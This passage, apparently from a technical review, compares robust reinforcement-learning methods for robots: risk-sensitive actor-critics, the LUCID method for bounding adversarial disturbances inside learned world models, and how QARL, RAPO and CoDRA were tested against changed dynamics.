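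For harder tasks, Granados and Pacheco used risky variants of simulated robot tasks in which they could verify risk aversion, and they report that rsEAC reliably learned risk-sensitive policies. This shows that deep networks can learn to avoid random losses that occur in training, which is a different skill from coping with a heavier robot at test time. They also say that an earlier exponential actor-critic by Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2023) learned faster and produced policies robust to model perturbations, but that its estimates were numerically unstable. The equivalence theorem makes such robustness plausible, but its guarantee is weak in a nearly deterministic simulator, where a small change in mass can produce a very large divergence.

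### Disturbances inside a learned world model

Some robots plan with a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions from data such as camera images. The model represents each situation as a latent state, a list of numbers that usually have no direct physical meaning. A designer therefore cannot restrain the adversary by limiting a force in newtons.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) bases its adversary on the world model's own uncertainty. For example, when a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the camera cannot measure the oil on the spatula, so the same motion sometimes succeeds and sometimes flips the egg. A probabilistic world model represents this as a spread of possible next states, and the adversary can shift probability toward the bad ones.

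The LUCID method restricts the adversary to predictions within a fixed KL divergence of the learned model's prediction, rather than penalizing divergence. It also excludes latent states unlike those in the training data. This second restriction is necessary because a world model can assign high probability to states that no physical situation would produce, and the adversary could use such a state to make a safe action look dangerous. A KL penalty alone would not prevent this, because a false prediction that the model already considers likely would incur little penalty.

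Seo and Bajcsy set the size of the permitted set by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a threshold that covers new outcomes with a specified frequency. On a real robot arm, a safety filter based on LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent. Using LUCID to choose among actions proposed by another policy raised the success rate from 35 to 70 percent. These hardware results are encouraging for a calibrated budget, but they don't show how a penalty would have performed.

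### How the tests compare

The table compares QARL and RAPO with two of the experiments that restrained the size of the force. The semi-competitive adversary is Ma and colleagues' driving opponent, which earns a bonus for staying below its limit, and CoDRA is the method based on the ratio of cost to disturbance.

| Method | Restraint at the end of training | Training seeds | Strengths of the restraint compared | Tests |
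|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive adversary | Cap and bonus | 1 | Several tried, one reported | New adversary, changed car parameters |
| CoDRA | Cap and cost ratio | 20 | None reported | Constant force, changed masses |
| QARL | Cap, with almost no penalty left | 10 | Speed of the curriculum only | New adversary, changed mass and friction |
| RAPO | Two KL budgets | 5 on the walking and running tasks | None reported | Changed parameters, random forces |

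None of these experiments reports results for a range of constant penalty weights, so they do not show how deep policies trade nominal performance for robustness, or whether they can become slightly more robust with little loss of nominal performance, as in the linear example. Only Zhang and colleagues' experiment on a small ring of discrete states compared learned policies across several values of $\lambda$ under changed dynamics.

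The ranking of methods also depends on the test. In Reddi and colleagues' results, MixedNE-LD was second only to QARL when mass and friction changed, but it was the second worst of the adversarial methods against a new adversary. A new adversary can look for weaknesses that a fixed change in mass would miss, but it can apply only the kinds of force that the designer permits. Changed parameters are closer to many real modeling errors, but a test over a few masses and friction levels can miss a dangerous combination. QARL's evidence is broader than RAPO's because it includes both kinds of test. RAPO is more relevant to KL-restrained dynamics because its restraint still applies at the end of training.
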